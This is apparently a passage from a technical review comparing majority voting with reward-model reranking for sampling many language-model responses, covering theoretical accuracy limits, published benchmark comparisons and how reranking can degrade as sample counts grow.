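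The second term is the chance that a wrong response wins. For each wrong response, F is the share of wrong responses that score above it, so F is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The chance that a random response, correct or wrong, scores below this one is ψ(F), so the chance that all N − 1 others do is ψ(F)^(N−1). The error is the average of ψ(F)^(N−1) over F, multiplied by N, because any of the N responses could win, and by 1 − p, the chance that a response is wrong. Only the order of the scores matters, so rescaling them does not change the error.

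For large N, the power N − 1 makes ψ(F)^(N−1) negligible except where ψ is close to 1, which is where F is close to 0. The limit therefore depends on the curve's bottom-left corner. If the curve leaves the origin with slope s, accuracy tends to

sp / (sp + 1 − p).

The slope measures how much more often a correct response reaches the highest scores than a wrong one does. With s = 9, the limit is 79% at p = 0.3 and 32% at p = 0.05. Reaching 95% at p = 0.3 would require a slope of about 44. Drawing more samples cannot make up for a shallow slope, and for a given slope the limit is lowest on the questions the model is least likely to answer correctly. However, if a scorer places some correct responses above every possible wrong one, its curve starts above zero and its accuracy tends to 100%.

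Dorner and colleagues found that rejection sampling, which draws responses one at a time until one passes a threshold, approaches the same accuracy limit as reranking as the threshold rises. If the curve is concave, meaning that its slope never increases from left to right, reranking never gets less accurate as N grows, and rejection sampling is at least as accurate as reranking for the same average number of samples. However, with rejection sampling a developer cannot fix the number of samples in advance or easily draw them in parallel.

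Accuracy at small N is a poor guide to accuracy as N grows without bound, because accuracy at N = 2 depends on the whole area under the scorer's ROC curve, while the limit depends on one corner of the curve. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for an imperfect scorer and any tested range of N, other scorers could give almost the same accuracy over that range and then tend to 0% or 100%. They saw a milder version of this when Qwen3-1.7B answered GSM8K questions and larger models judged the answers. On one question, accuracy was nearly the same with every judge up to N = 3 and then diverged. On the full test set, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B did equally well as judges at small N, but their results differed at larger N.

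The formula also matched accuracy closely on the individual questions they checked, which is good evidence that the formula is right. But they estimated each curve from the same 1,000 responses they resampled to measure accuracy, so the match doesn't show that a developer could predict accuracy from a small pilot.

The result applies to one question at a time, so a curve computed over a whole benchmark can be misleading. On SWE-bench Verified, Iyengar found that a scorer's average score for a task correlated at 0.59 with how often the task was solved. Part of the scorer's measured performance came from separating easy tasks from hard ones, which doesn't help it choose between two patches for the same task. The area under the curve was 0.79 across all tasks but 0.75 within a task.

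### How many samples each method needs

*Sample complexity* is the number of samples a method needs to reach a given accuracy. Recall that voting needs on the order of 1/Δ² samples, where Δ is the probability of the correct answer minus that of the most likely wrong one. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* shows that reranking needs only on the order of 1/Δ. For an error of at most 5%, its formulas guarantee success with these numbers:

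| Δ | Voting | Reranking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 267 | 40 |
| 0.01 | about 60,000 | 600 |

In majority voting, the correct answer leads its main rival by about NΔ votes after N samples, but chance shifts that lead by something on the order of √N. The lead is reliable only when NΔ is larger than √N, so N must exceed 1/Δ². Reranking with a perfect scorer, by contrast, needs only one correct response. The correct answer has a probability of at least Δ, so a few multiples of 1/Δ samples will usually include it.

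The theorem makes the strong assumptions that Δ is positive, which makes the correct answer the mode, and that the scorer gives its highest score only to the correct answer. Under the second assumption, reranking accuracy equals coverage. The paper argues that the second assumption loses no generality because, when Δ is positive, the model's own probability for each answer is a score of this kind. But a developer doesn't know those probabilities. Voting uses samples to estimate which is largest, whereas the theorem assumes the scorer already has this information.

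With a perfect scorer, reranking needs fewer samples than the bound suggests. If the correct answer has probability 0.40 and its main rival 0.25, six samples contain a correct response 95% of the time, while a vote needs about 80 samples to beat that rival as reliably. A perfect scorer would also succeed when Δ is negative, where voting fails. With an imperfect scorer, the order 1/Δ no longer holds, and there may be no N that brings the error down to 5%. The theorem shows only how valuable a perfect scorer would be, although the paper presents it as support for the view that reranking generally does better on reasoning tasks.

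### When voting overtakes reranking

Consider a set of questions that the model answers correctly 30% of the time, with a scorer that only passes or fails each response. It passes 90% of correct responses and 10% of wrong ones. For a single response, the possible outcomes are:

| | Passes | Fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Wrong | 0.07 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Total | 0.34 | 0.66 | 1.00 |

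All passing responses tie for the highest score, so the program picks one of them at random. That response is correct with probability 0.27/0.34, or about 79%. If nothing passes, which happens with probability 0.66^N, the program picks from the failures and is right with probability 0.03/0.66. Combining the two cases gives

accuracy = (1 − 0.66^N) × 0.27/0.34 + 0.66^N × 0.03/0.66.

| N | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | Limit |
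|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reranking accuracy | 30.0% | 46.8% | 65.2% | 76.7% | 79.3% | 79.4% |

Reranking gains little beyond 16 samples, because more samples make it nearly certain that at least one response passes but don't change the share of passing responses that are correct.

As the number of samples grows, the accuracy of voting on the same questions approaches the share of questions whose most common answer is correct. A correct answer sampled with probability 0.3 can be the most common if the wrong responses are scattered over many answers, but not if 40% of responses agree on one mistake. With enough samples, voting is more accurate than reranking if the most common answer is correct on more than 79% of the questions, and less accurate if it is correct on fewer.

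Reranking may be ahead at practical values of N even when voting has the higher limit. Suppose the mode is correct on 90% of the questions, where the main rival has probability 0.2, and on the other 10% one wrong answer has probability 0.4. Assume the remaining wrong answers are too scattered to affect the vote. By a normal approximation, voting needs about 60 samples to pass 79%, so a developer who stopped at 16 would choose reranking.

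The break-even point depends much more on wrong responses that pass than on correct ones that fail. If the scorer passed 5% of wrong responses instead of 10%, reranking's limit would rise from 79% to 89%. If it passed every correct response but still passed 10% of wrong ones, the limit would rise only to 81%. The break-even point is also lower on harder questions. At p = 0.1, the original scorer's limit is 50%, because as many wrong responses pass as correct ones. A real benchmark mixes questions with different values of p and different error rates, so its break-even point is the average of the questions' limits.

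### Why diverse sampling affects the methods differently

Varying the prompt between samples, for example by adding a different hint each time, can make voting less accurate even when it raises coverage, but it can still help reranking.

This example uses two questions and the slope of 9 from the previous example. With the original prompt, the model is right 60% of the time on the first question and never on the second. With varied prompts, it is right 35% of the time on the first and 10% on the second, and the most common answer to both questions is now wrong.

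| Average over the two questions | Original prompt | Varied prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage at N = 50 | 50% | nearly 100% |
| Limit of reranking | 47% | 66% |
| Limit of voting | 50% | 0% |

Reranking improves overall because it can choose a correct answer that isn't the most common one. Its accuracy limit falls from 93% to 83% on the easier question but rises by 50 points on the harder one. Voting now gets the easier question wrong and still gets the harder one wrong. If the correct answer had remained the most common on the easier question, voting's limit across the two questions would have stayed at 50%.

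Greater variety can also hurt reranking when the scorer is imperfect. Suppose the varied prompts raised the success rate on the harder question only to 1%. Coverage at 50 samples would rise from 50% to about 70%, but reranking's limit would fall slightly, from 47% to 46%. This calculation also assumes that the slope stays at 9, but new prompts may produce new kinds of mistakes that the scorer rates more highly.

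*On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* proves that varied prompts make coverage rise faster and cannot increase the share of questions that remain unsolved at large N. The proof requires that the prompts differ in how often they succeed and that none is much worse overall than the original. In the experiments, adding ideas from four models to GPT-4o-mini's prompts raised coverage at 100 solutions per problem from 73% to 79% on MATH, from 78.5% to 87% on MMLU-Pro and from 91% to 95% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Irrelevant ideas, such as baking suggestions for mathematics problems, did not help. With majority voting on MATH, varied prompts gave no consistent improvement.

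These experiments are much better evidence about coverage than about reranking. The paper often uses "Best-of-N" for cases where a perfect check picks out any correct response. In its test with a judge on MATH, varied prompts still helped, but a problem counted as solved if any of the ten highest-rated solutions was correct. A system that can return only one answer would need the judge to rank a correct solution first.

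## Measured comparisons as the number of samples grows

The limits of voting and reranking depend on the generator and scorer, so only experiments can show which rule works better. Several research groups have tested both on the same pools of samples. Reranking did better in two prominent results from before 2025, but in many later comparisons voting beat reward models trained specifically to choose among samples.

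### Results from before 2025

Lightman and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 to generate solutions and drew 1,860 for each of 500 problems from the MATH test set. They chose among them by voting, with an outcome reward model, and with a process reward model trained on human labels they had collected for individual solution steps. The outcome model did slightly better than voting. The process model beat both at every sample count, by a margin that widened as the count grew, and reached 78.2% of problems solved.

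They also tried the three methods on AP exams (American high-school subject tests) and AMC papers (mathematics contests) published after GPT-4's training data was collected, with 100 solutions per question.

| Exam | Questions | Voting | Outcome model | Process model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
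| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

The outcome model beat majority voting overall only because of the contest problems. It did worse than majority voting on all three AP subjects, with the largest gap, 11 points, in calculus.

Brown and colleagues' 2024 results on MATH were much less encouraging, since both rules barely improved beyond 100 samples while coverage kept rising. The scorers may account for much of the difference from the GPT-4 experiment. Brown and colleagues reranked with ArmoRM, a small general-purpose reward model. Lightman and colleagues trained their scorer from GPT-4, using human labels that included solutions to 4,500 problems from the MATH test set. They held back only the other 500 for evaluation, so the training data was unusually close to the evaluation questions.

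OpenAI's announcement of its o1 reasoning model, *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), reports that o1 scored 74% on the AIME 2024 contest with one sample, 83% with a vote over 64 samples, and 93% when a learned scoring function reranked 1,000 samples. The final ten-point gain came with both a different selection rule and about sixteen times as many samples. A vote over the same 1,000 samples would have separated the two effects.

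### Twelve reward models and one vote

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) of Alibaba's Qwen team tested many scorers directly in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They drew eight solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, on seven benchmarks ranging from GSM8K to olympiad problems and the science questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test. They then repeated the test with the 72-billion-parameter version generating the solutions. The table gives average accuracy over the seven benchmarks. All the scorers are process reward models except Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, which is an outcome model.

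| Selection rule, N = 8 | 7B generator | 72B generator |
|---|---|---|
| EurusPRM-Stage1 | 61.6% | 67.7% |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | 62.0% | 67.7% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 64.2% | 68.1% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 64.2% | 69.4% |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 64.2% | 68.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd | 64.3% | 69.5% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 64.8% | 69.2% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 64.9% | 69.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 64.9% | 69.4% |
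| **Voting** | **66.2%** | **70.2%** |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 67.6% | 69.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B | 68.9% | 70.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 69.3% | 70.7% |
| Coverage | 74.7% | 77.5% |

With the smaller generator, nine of the twelve scorers did worse than voting, by 1.3 to 4.6 points. With the larger one, ten did worse, and the other two beat voting by about half a point. The three scorers that beat voting with either generator all come from the Qwen team. The two best have 72 billion parameters, about ten times as many as the 7B generator, so at equal N, reranking with them took far more compute than voting.

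The rule for combining step scores doesn't explain the losses. Zhang and colleagues multiplied the scores in the main comparison and also tried using only the lowest score or only the last step's score. Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B averaged between 64.1% and 64.5% under all three rules, about two points below voting.

### From 8 samples to 64

Zhang and colleagues also ran the 7B generator with 64 samples per problem, on a partly different set of benchmarks. Three appear in both experiments: Minerva Math, which consists of university-level science and mathematics problems, the English version of a Chinese university entrance exam (GaoKao 2023), and OlympiadBench. Averaging these three shows how some of the scorers fared against voting as N grew:

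| Scorer | Lead over voting, N = 8 | Lead over voting, N = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | +3.4 | +3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B | +3.2 | +3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | +2.2 | +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | −1.9 | −0.9 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | −1.4 | −3.1 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | −3.1 | −4.4 |
| EurusPRM-Stage1 | −6.0 | −8.5 |

The two large scorers kept their lead, but the best small scorer lost most of its lead. Of the nine scorers already behind at eight samples, seven were further behind at 64. This fits the success condition for reranking, since a larger pool gives a weak scorer more wrong responses to overrate.

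On Minerva Math, voting accuracy fell from 41.2% at eight samples to 34.6% at 64, and accuracy also fell with all twelve scorers, even though coverage rose. Such a uniform drop suggests that the two runs differed in some setting other than N, so comparing the leads is safer than comparing the accuracies. On the other two benchmarks, coverage rose by about 10 points, reranking accuracy with the 72B process model by 5 and voting accuracy by 4. Unlike in Brown and colleagues' experiment, both rules gained from the extra samples, but coverage again grew much faster.

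Across the six benchmarks used at N = 64, voting averaged 56.3%. Reranking averaged 56.1% with the 7B process model, 59.2% with the 72B process model and 60.5% with the 72B outcome model. The outcome model's first place depends on very few questions. Reranking with it got 11 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems right, compared with 7 for the 72B process model and 5 for voting. On AMC 2023, voting got 31 of the 40 problems right, more than reranking with any of the twelve scorers.

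### Thirty setups at 128 samples

Rakhsha and colleagues tested three small generators with two reward models on five benchmarks, mainly to evaluate their own rule for combining votes and scores. For each of 500 questions per benchmark, they drew 512 responses at temperature 1 and split them into four pools of 128. The reward models were ArmoRM, with 8 billion parameters, and GRM, with 3 billion. Each ranked highest for its size on the reasoning tasks in RewardBench, a test of reward models. The team later added a newer 8B reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. Figures in bold are better than the majority vote's.

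| Benchmark | Generator | Voting | ArmoRM | GRM | Skywork-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Llama-3.1-8B | 60.65 | 51.55 | 56.65 | 54.50 |
| MATH500 | Gemma-2-9B | 52.90 | 52.20 | **54.95** | **55.85** |
| MATH500 | Qwen2.5-3B | 66.40 | 60.60 | 63.95 | 63.35 |
| MMLU-Pro, mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B | 62.95 | 61.40 | **64.10** | 60.10 |
| MMLU-Pro, mathematics | Gemma-2-9B | 49.95 | **60.45** | **56.15** | **54.20** |
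| MMLU-Pro, mathematics | Qwen2.5-3B | 65.60 | **65.95** | **66.10** | **67.80** |
| MMLU-Pro, chemistry | Llama-3.1-8B | 50.25 | 49.70 | **53.05** | **57.23** |
| MMLU-Pro, chemistry | Gemma-2-9B | 43.40 | **56.60** | **49.25** | **53.20** |
| MMLU-Pro, chemistry | Qwen2.5-3B | 52.50 | 48.05 | 49.00 | **57.70** |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 88.15 | **89.00** | 87.15 | 85.15 |
| GSM8K | Gemma-2-9B | 80.55 | **84.20** | **81.20** | **80.98** |
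| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-3B | 80.40 | **83.85** | **80.95** | **82.37** |
| CommonsenseQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 75.75 | **77.80** | **78.05** | **77.00** |
| CommonsenseQA | Gemma-2-9B | 79.25 | **81.20** | **80.55** | **80.15** |
| CommonsenseQA | Qwen2.5-3B | 76.20 | **80.15** | **77.70** | **78.85** |

Reranking beats voting in 20 of the 30 setups with ArmoRM and GRM and trails in the other 10. Its average lead is only 1.1 points, and results range from 9.1 points behind voting (Llama with ArmoRM on MATH500) to 13.2 points ahead (Gemma with ArmoRM on chemistry).

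Thirteen of the thirty margins are smaller than two points, and some of those could be noise. Most of the standard errors that Rakhsha and colleagues report are about one point, but their calculation treats four runs on the same question as independent trials. The uncertainty about results on new questions is therefore larger than the reported errors.

Much of reranking's advantage over voting comes from one generator, Gemma, with which it leads in nine of ten setups, by 4.5 points on average. With Llama and Qwen, it leads in 11 of 20 and trails by 0.6 points on average. The tables don't show why voting does so badly with Gemma on MMLU-Pro. Gemma may repeat mistakes that reward models easily recognize, or many of its responses may lack a readable answer.

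These figures are for a single pool size, but Rakhsha and colleagues also compared reranking all 128 responses with reranking smaller subsets, using Gemma and ArmoRM on the MMLU-Pro mathematics questions. Using fewer responses hurt performance most on questions that Gemma seldom answered correctly but whose responses ArmoRM ranked accurately. On such questions, a larger pool is more likely to contain a correct response, which ArmoRM can then identify.

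### Logical reasoning

Most comparisons use mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, used logic and language instead. They built chains of symbolic deductions, inserted one known error into a copy of each, and recomputed the steps after it. They translated the chains into ordinary sentences and trained process reward models on 20,000 such examples. The models ranked eight responses per question by their lowest step score.

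| Dataset | Llama-3.1-8B: voting | Llama-3.1-8B: reranking | Qwen2.5-7B: voting | Qwen2.5-7B: reranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO (first-order logic) | 52.5% | 62.5% | 55.7% | 58.4% |
| LogicNLI (logical inference) | 38.7% | 47.3% | 39.2% | 52.7% |
| MMLU-Pro without mathematics | 47.0% | 58.4% | 40.4% | 45.8% |
| ANLI (everyday inference) | 79.0% | 77.2% | 80.2% | 69.1% |
| Temporal sequences | 72.0% | 56.9% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
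| Tracking objects | 56.0% | 39.6% | 31.3% | 56.2% |
| HANS (misleading inferences) | 81.1% | 72.1% | 63.2% | 78.0% |
| Average as printed | 57.4% | 59.1% | 54.0% | 61.5% |

With Qwen, reranking leads on six of the seven datasets and by 7.5 points on average. The Llama result is unclear because the published numbers are inconsistent. Chi and Wang report a higher average for reranking, but voting leads on four of the seven datasets, and its seven scores average 60.9%, not the reported 57.4%. They also report 60.4% coverage on the temporal questions, below the 72.0% for voting on the same responses, which is impossible because voting can't return a correct answer that no response gave.

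A misprint in the temporal column could explain all of this. If voting scored about 48% there and coverage was about 97%, both printed averages would be right, and reranking would lead on four datasets instead of three. Without a correction to the paper, the Llama comparison doesn't show which rule is better.

### Newer reasoning models

Zhang, Rakhsha, Chi and their colleagues used only generators from 2024, none of which was trained to reason at length as o1 was, so their results are weaker evidence about the reasoning models released since.

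Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, studied eight open models, six of them reasoning models, on AIME problems and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They generated more than 30 billion tokens. They compared a vote over all responses with votes over only the shortest or longest ones, and with beam search, which keeps and extends the partial responses to which the model gives the highest probability. They used no reward model, so their results can't show whether voting or reranking works better.

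Beam search also selects by score, but it uses the model's own probability as the score and selects before the responses are finished. For the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, accuracy dropped sharply once the beam held more than two partial responses. Accuracy stayed flat or declined for GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B as the beam widened.

Response length is another score that takes no extra computation, and its usefulness varied by model. Agarwal and colleagues split the problems into easy and hard by average accuracy, and split each model's responses into short and long by that model's median length.

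| Model | Easy, short | Easy, long | Hard, short | Hard, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 72% | 61% | 48% |
| QwQ-32B | 91% | 70% | 58% | 58% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 85% | 48% | 53% |
| Qwen3-32B | 75% | 63% | 22% | 45% |

A rule that preferred short responses would help DeepSeek-R1 on both easy and hard problems. The same rule would hurt Qwen3-32B on hard problems, where its short responses are right half as often as its long ones. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that different reinforcement-learning methods caused this difference. A reward model that learned to favour short responses from one model's solutions could score another model's solutions incorrectly.

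### Does a better scorer explain the results?

Whether reranking beats voting depends on the quality of the scorer. On identical pools from the 7B Qwen generator, the twelve scorers ranged from 61.6% to 69.3%. Voting scored higher than the EurusPRM models and lower than the 72B models.

Zhang and colleagues also came close to isolating the effect of training. They trained the same 7B starting model on labels from different sources, then tested the resulting scorers on reranking and on ProcessBench, where a scorer must find the first wrong step in a solution or recognize that there is none.

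| Source of the training labels | Reranking, N = 8 | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo labels, public Math-Shepherd data | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Human labels, PRM800K | 64.9% | 56.5 |
| A judge's labels on Qwen solutions | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Monte Carlo labels on Qwen solutions | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Monte Carlo labels confirmed by a judge (Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B) | 67.6% | 73.5 |

Voting scored 66.2% on the same pools, so better training moved a scorer of fixed size from below voting to above it. Filtering for agreement between a judge and the Monte Carlo labels explains only part of this improvement. When Zhang and colleagues applied that filter to the 860,000 solutions behind the fourth row, reranking hardly changed. It improved more clearly when they started from 3 million examples and kept the half on which the judge and the labels agreed.

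Other measures of quality predict reranking poorly, which is a problem for this explanation. Human labels produced a much better detector of wrong steps than unfiltered Monte Carlo labels did, but a slightly worse reranker. The 72B outcome model scored only 38.9 on ProcessBench but was the second-best reranker of the twelve. Zhang and colleagues point out that generators often reach correct answers through flawed steps. A strict step scorer gives these responses low scores, which hurts its results on a benchmark that checks only final answers.

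Rankings of reward models are not a much more reliable guide. ArmoRM and GRM led their size classes on RewardBench, but reranking with them lost to voting in five of six setups on MATH500. Across the fifteen setups, reranking beat voting by an average of about 1.5 points with the newer Skywork model, 1.2 with ArmoRM and 0.9 with GRM. But reranking with Skywork also lost on MATH500 with Llama and Qwen. A good reward model can make reranking win, but a developer may not know which one is good enough until after running the comparison.

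### Does distance from the training data explain them?

A scorer may fail when questions or responses differ from those it learned from. The clearest test is the scorer that Zhang and colleagues trained on PRM800K, because all those labels belong to problems from the MATH dataset. With the 7B generator, its lead over voting on each benchmark was:

| GSM8K | MATH | College Math | OlympiadBench | GaoKao 2023 | MMLU science | Minerva Math |
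|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −1.3 | −2.9 | −4.1 |

The scorer does about as well as voting on MATH and similar problems, and falls furthest behind on the two benchmarks that contain science. With the 72B generator, it beats voting on four benchmarks and nearly matches it on two more, but trails by 8.3 points on the MMLU questions, which alone accounts for its lower average.

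Lightman and colleagues' outcome model fits the same pattern. It was trained on MATH problems, many of which come from contests such as the AMC, and it beat voting on the AMC papers but lost on the school exams. Their process model beat voting on all four tests, so a strong reward model can still outperform voting on problems that differ somewhat from its training data.

A reranker may also work better when its training solutions come from models similar to the generator. Zhang and colleagues got a better reranker from their own Monte Carlo labels on solutions from Qwen models than from the public Math-Shepherd labels (65.9% versus 64.3%), but their dataset was also about twice as large.

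Distance from the training data explains other results less well. Chi and Wang's scorers, trained on symbolic deductions, helped with both generators on FOLIO and LogicNLI, which resemble the training data, but they also helped on general MMLU-Pro questions, which don't. On HANS, reranking trailed voting by 9.0 points with Llama and led by 14.8 with Qwen, although the training examples were of the same kind for both. In Rakhsha and colleagues' experiments, reranking won on CommonsenseQA in all six setups but on MATH500 in only one. Distance would explain this if the two reward models had been trained on more everyday reasoning than contest mathematics, but the experiments didn't test that.

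Answer format alone probably doesn't explain why MATH500 differs from CommonsenseQA and MMLU-Pro. Those two benchmarks list answer options, which may make the most common answer more likely to be wrong. But GSM8K, like MATH500, has no options, and reranking still won there in five of six setups.

### Does a stronger generator favour voting?

A stronger generator gives the correct answer more often, which makes it more likely to be the most common one. Rakhsha and colleagues work through a case that shows how abruptly this can change the winner. A question has two possible answers, and the model is right with probability p. The reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, plus random noise from an exponential distribution with mean β. Above a score of 1, the chance that a correct response exceeds any given score is always e^(1/β) times the chance that a wrong one does. As N grows,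 reranking accuracy therefore approaches

e^(1/β)p / (1 − p + e^(1/β)p),

which is the limit from the ROC analysis with slope e^(1/β). With β = 0.5, the slope is about 7.4. Reranking then tends to 83% at p = 0.4 and 92% at p = 0.6, while voting jumps from 0% to 100%. A modest improvement in the generator turns a lead of 83 points for reranking into a deficit of 8.

Zhang and colleagues' data allow a check on real models, because they used the 72B outcome model to rerank eight responses from each of three generators. Its average lead over voting across the seven benchmarks was 4.0 points with the general model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 2.7 with the 7B mathematics model and 0.6 with the 72B mathematics model. Separating the MMLU science questions from the other six benchmarks changes the picture:

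| Generator | Voting, MMLU science | Reranking, MMLU science | Lead, MMLU science | Average lead, other six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 61.9% | 75.6% | +13.7 | +2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 73.8% | 78.7% | +4.9 | +2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct | 84.9% | 80.1% | −4.8 | +1.5 |

On the six mathematics benchmarks, reranking's lead over voting shrank only a little as the generator improved. On the science questions, voting gained 23 points, while reranking gained fewer than five. The scorer seems to have limited reranking to about 80% on these questions, even with the strongest generator.

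When the results are split the same way, the 7B process model's loss to voting with the 72B generator, 69.9% to 70.2%, comes mainly from the science questions. The process model lost by 8.5 points there and by 1.1 on Minerva Math, but it beat voting on the other five mathematics benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues interpret the overall loss more broadly, as a sign that a 7B scorer struggles to supervise a 72B model.

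Generator strength alone doesn't predict whether voting or reranking scores higher either. In Rakhsha and colleagues' table, voting scores about the same with Gemma on MATH500 as with Qwen on chemistry, 52.9% and 52.5%, but reranking with ArmoRM trails by 0.7 points in one case and by 4.5 in the other. On GSM8K, where voting exceeds 80%, reranking usually scores higher. Lightman and colleagues' exam results can't separate the effect of generator strength from that of distance from the outcome model's training data, because the AMC problems were both the closest to that data and the hardest for the generator.

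The three explanations fit the results best when taken together. Reranking tends to beat majority voting when the scorer identifies correct answers in a subject more reliably than the generator's consensus does. Size, subject and training data all affect which is more reliable, and none of these experiments varied them one at a time.

### The main results side by side

The benchmarks and sample counts differ between rows, so only the two accuracies within a row are comparable. In the o1 row, the sample counts also differ between the two rules.

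| Source | Generator | Scorer | Benchmark | N | Voting | Reranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightman and colleagues | Fine-tuned GPT-4 | Outcome model | Four exams | 100 | 61.3% | 63.8% |
| Lightman and colleagues | Fine-tuned GPT-4 | Process model | Four exams | 100 | 61.3% | 72.9% |
| OpenAI | o1 | Learned scoring function | AIME 2024 | 64 (voting), 1,000 (reranking) | 83% | 93% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Seven benchmarks | 8 | 66.2% | 64.2% |
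| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Seven benchmarks | 8 | 66.2% | 67.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-72B | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Seven benchmarks | 8 | 70.2% | 69.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Six benchmarks | 64 | 56.3% | 56.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Six benchmarks | 64 | 56.3% | 59.2% |
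| Rakhsha and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | ArmoRM | MATH500 | 128 | 60.65% | 51.55% |
| Rakhsha and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | GRM | MATH500 | 128 | 52.90% | 54.95% |
| Rakhsha and colleagues | Three models | ArmoRM and GRM | Average of 30 setups | 128 | 65.7% | 66.7% |
| Chi and Wang | Llama-3.1-8B | Their process model | Seven logic and language sets | 8 | 57.4% printed, 60.9% from the entries | 59.1% |
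| Chi and Wang | Qwen2.5-7B | Their process model | Seven logic and language sets | 8 | 54.0% | 61.5% |

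## When more samples make reranking worse

As the number of samples grows, reranking accuracy may keep rising, level off, or peak and then fall, sometimes below the accuracy of a single response. Only a fall counts as over-optimization. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, most of the weak scorers were further behind voting at 64 samples than at 8. That alone doesn't show that the scorers' accuracy fell, because the gap also widens when both methods improve but voting improves faster.

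### How a rare error takes over

If 1% of a model's responses to a question are wrong but always get the highest reward-model scores, reranking picks one of them whenever the pool contains one. With N samples, the probability of this is 1 − 0.99^N, which is 10% at N = 10, 63% at N = 100 and nearly 100% at N = 1,000. In majority voting, these wrong responses get about 1% of the votes regardless of N.

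Suppose also that 50% of responses are correct and the remaining 49% are ordinary mistakes. The scorer gives 1 to the rare errors, 0.99 to correct responses and 0 to ordinary mistakes. Reranking then picks a correct response if the pool contains at least one and no rare errors, so its accuracy is 0.99^N − 0.49^N.

| N | 1 | 6 | 10 | 69 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns a rare error | 1.0% | 5.9% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 63.4% | nearly 100% |
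| Accuracy | 50.0% | 92.8% | 90.4% | 50.0% | 36.6% | nearly 0% |

Accuracy peaks at six samples, and from 69 samples on, reranking is less accurate than a single response. Yet the scorer looks excellent by the usual measure. It ranks a random correct response above a random wrong one 98% of the time, because only one wrong response in fifty is a rare error.

### Plateaus and imperfect unit tests

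If the rare errors tied with correct responses instead of beating them, accuracy would never fall. It would level off at 0.50/0.51, or 98%, as it did with the earlier pass/fail scorer.

Unit tests create ties of this kind, because a wrong program that passes every test looks the same as a right one. In *Inference Scaling fLaws* (2024), Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan found that such programs limit the benefit of drawing more samples by putting a ceiling on accuracy. In the first example, by contrast, accuracy collapses.

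If a wrong program is worse than no program, drawing more samples can do increasing harm even when accuracy has levelled off. Suppose a system draws programs until one passes, gives up after N attempts, and gains one point for a right program and loses one for a wrong program. On half of the tasks, each attempt has a 50% chance of producing a right program that passes and a 2% chance of a wrong one that passes. On the other half, the chances are 1% and 5%.

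| N | 1 | 4 | 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right program returned | 25.5% | 47.4% | 51.9% | 56.4% |
| Wrong program returned | 3.5% | 11.0% | 21.1% | 43.6% |
| Average points | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.13 |

The share of tasks solved never falls with more attempts, but the best number of attempts is four. After four attempts, nearly all the easier tasks are finished, and most of the additional programs that pass are wrong.

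### The first measured declines

In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter verifier (their term for an outcome reward model) to rank sampled solutions to GSM8K problems. Accuracy rose until they ranked about 400 solutions per problem, then began to fall. They suggested that a large enough search finds "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier", and they used 100 solutions in most of their experiments. They also found that a verifier much smaller than the generator still worked well, and suspected that it relied on fairly coarse heuristics. Such heuristics may be accurate on ordinary solutions but fail on unusual ones.

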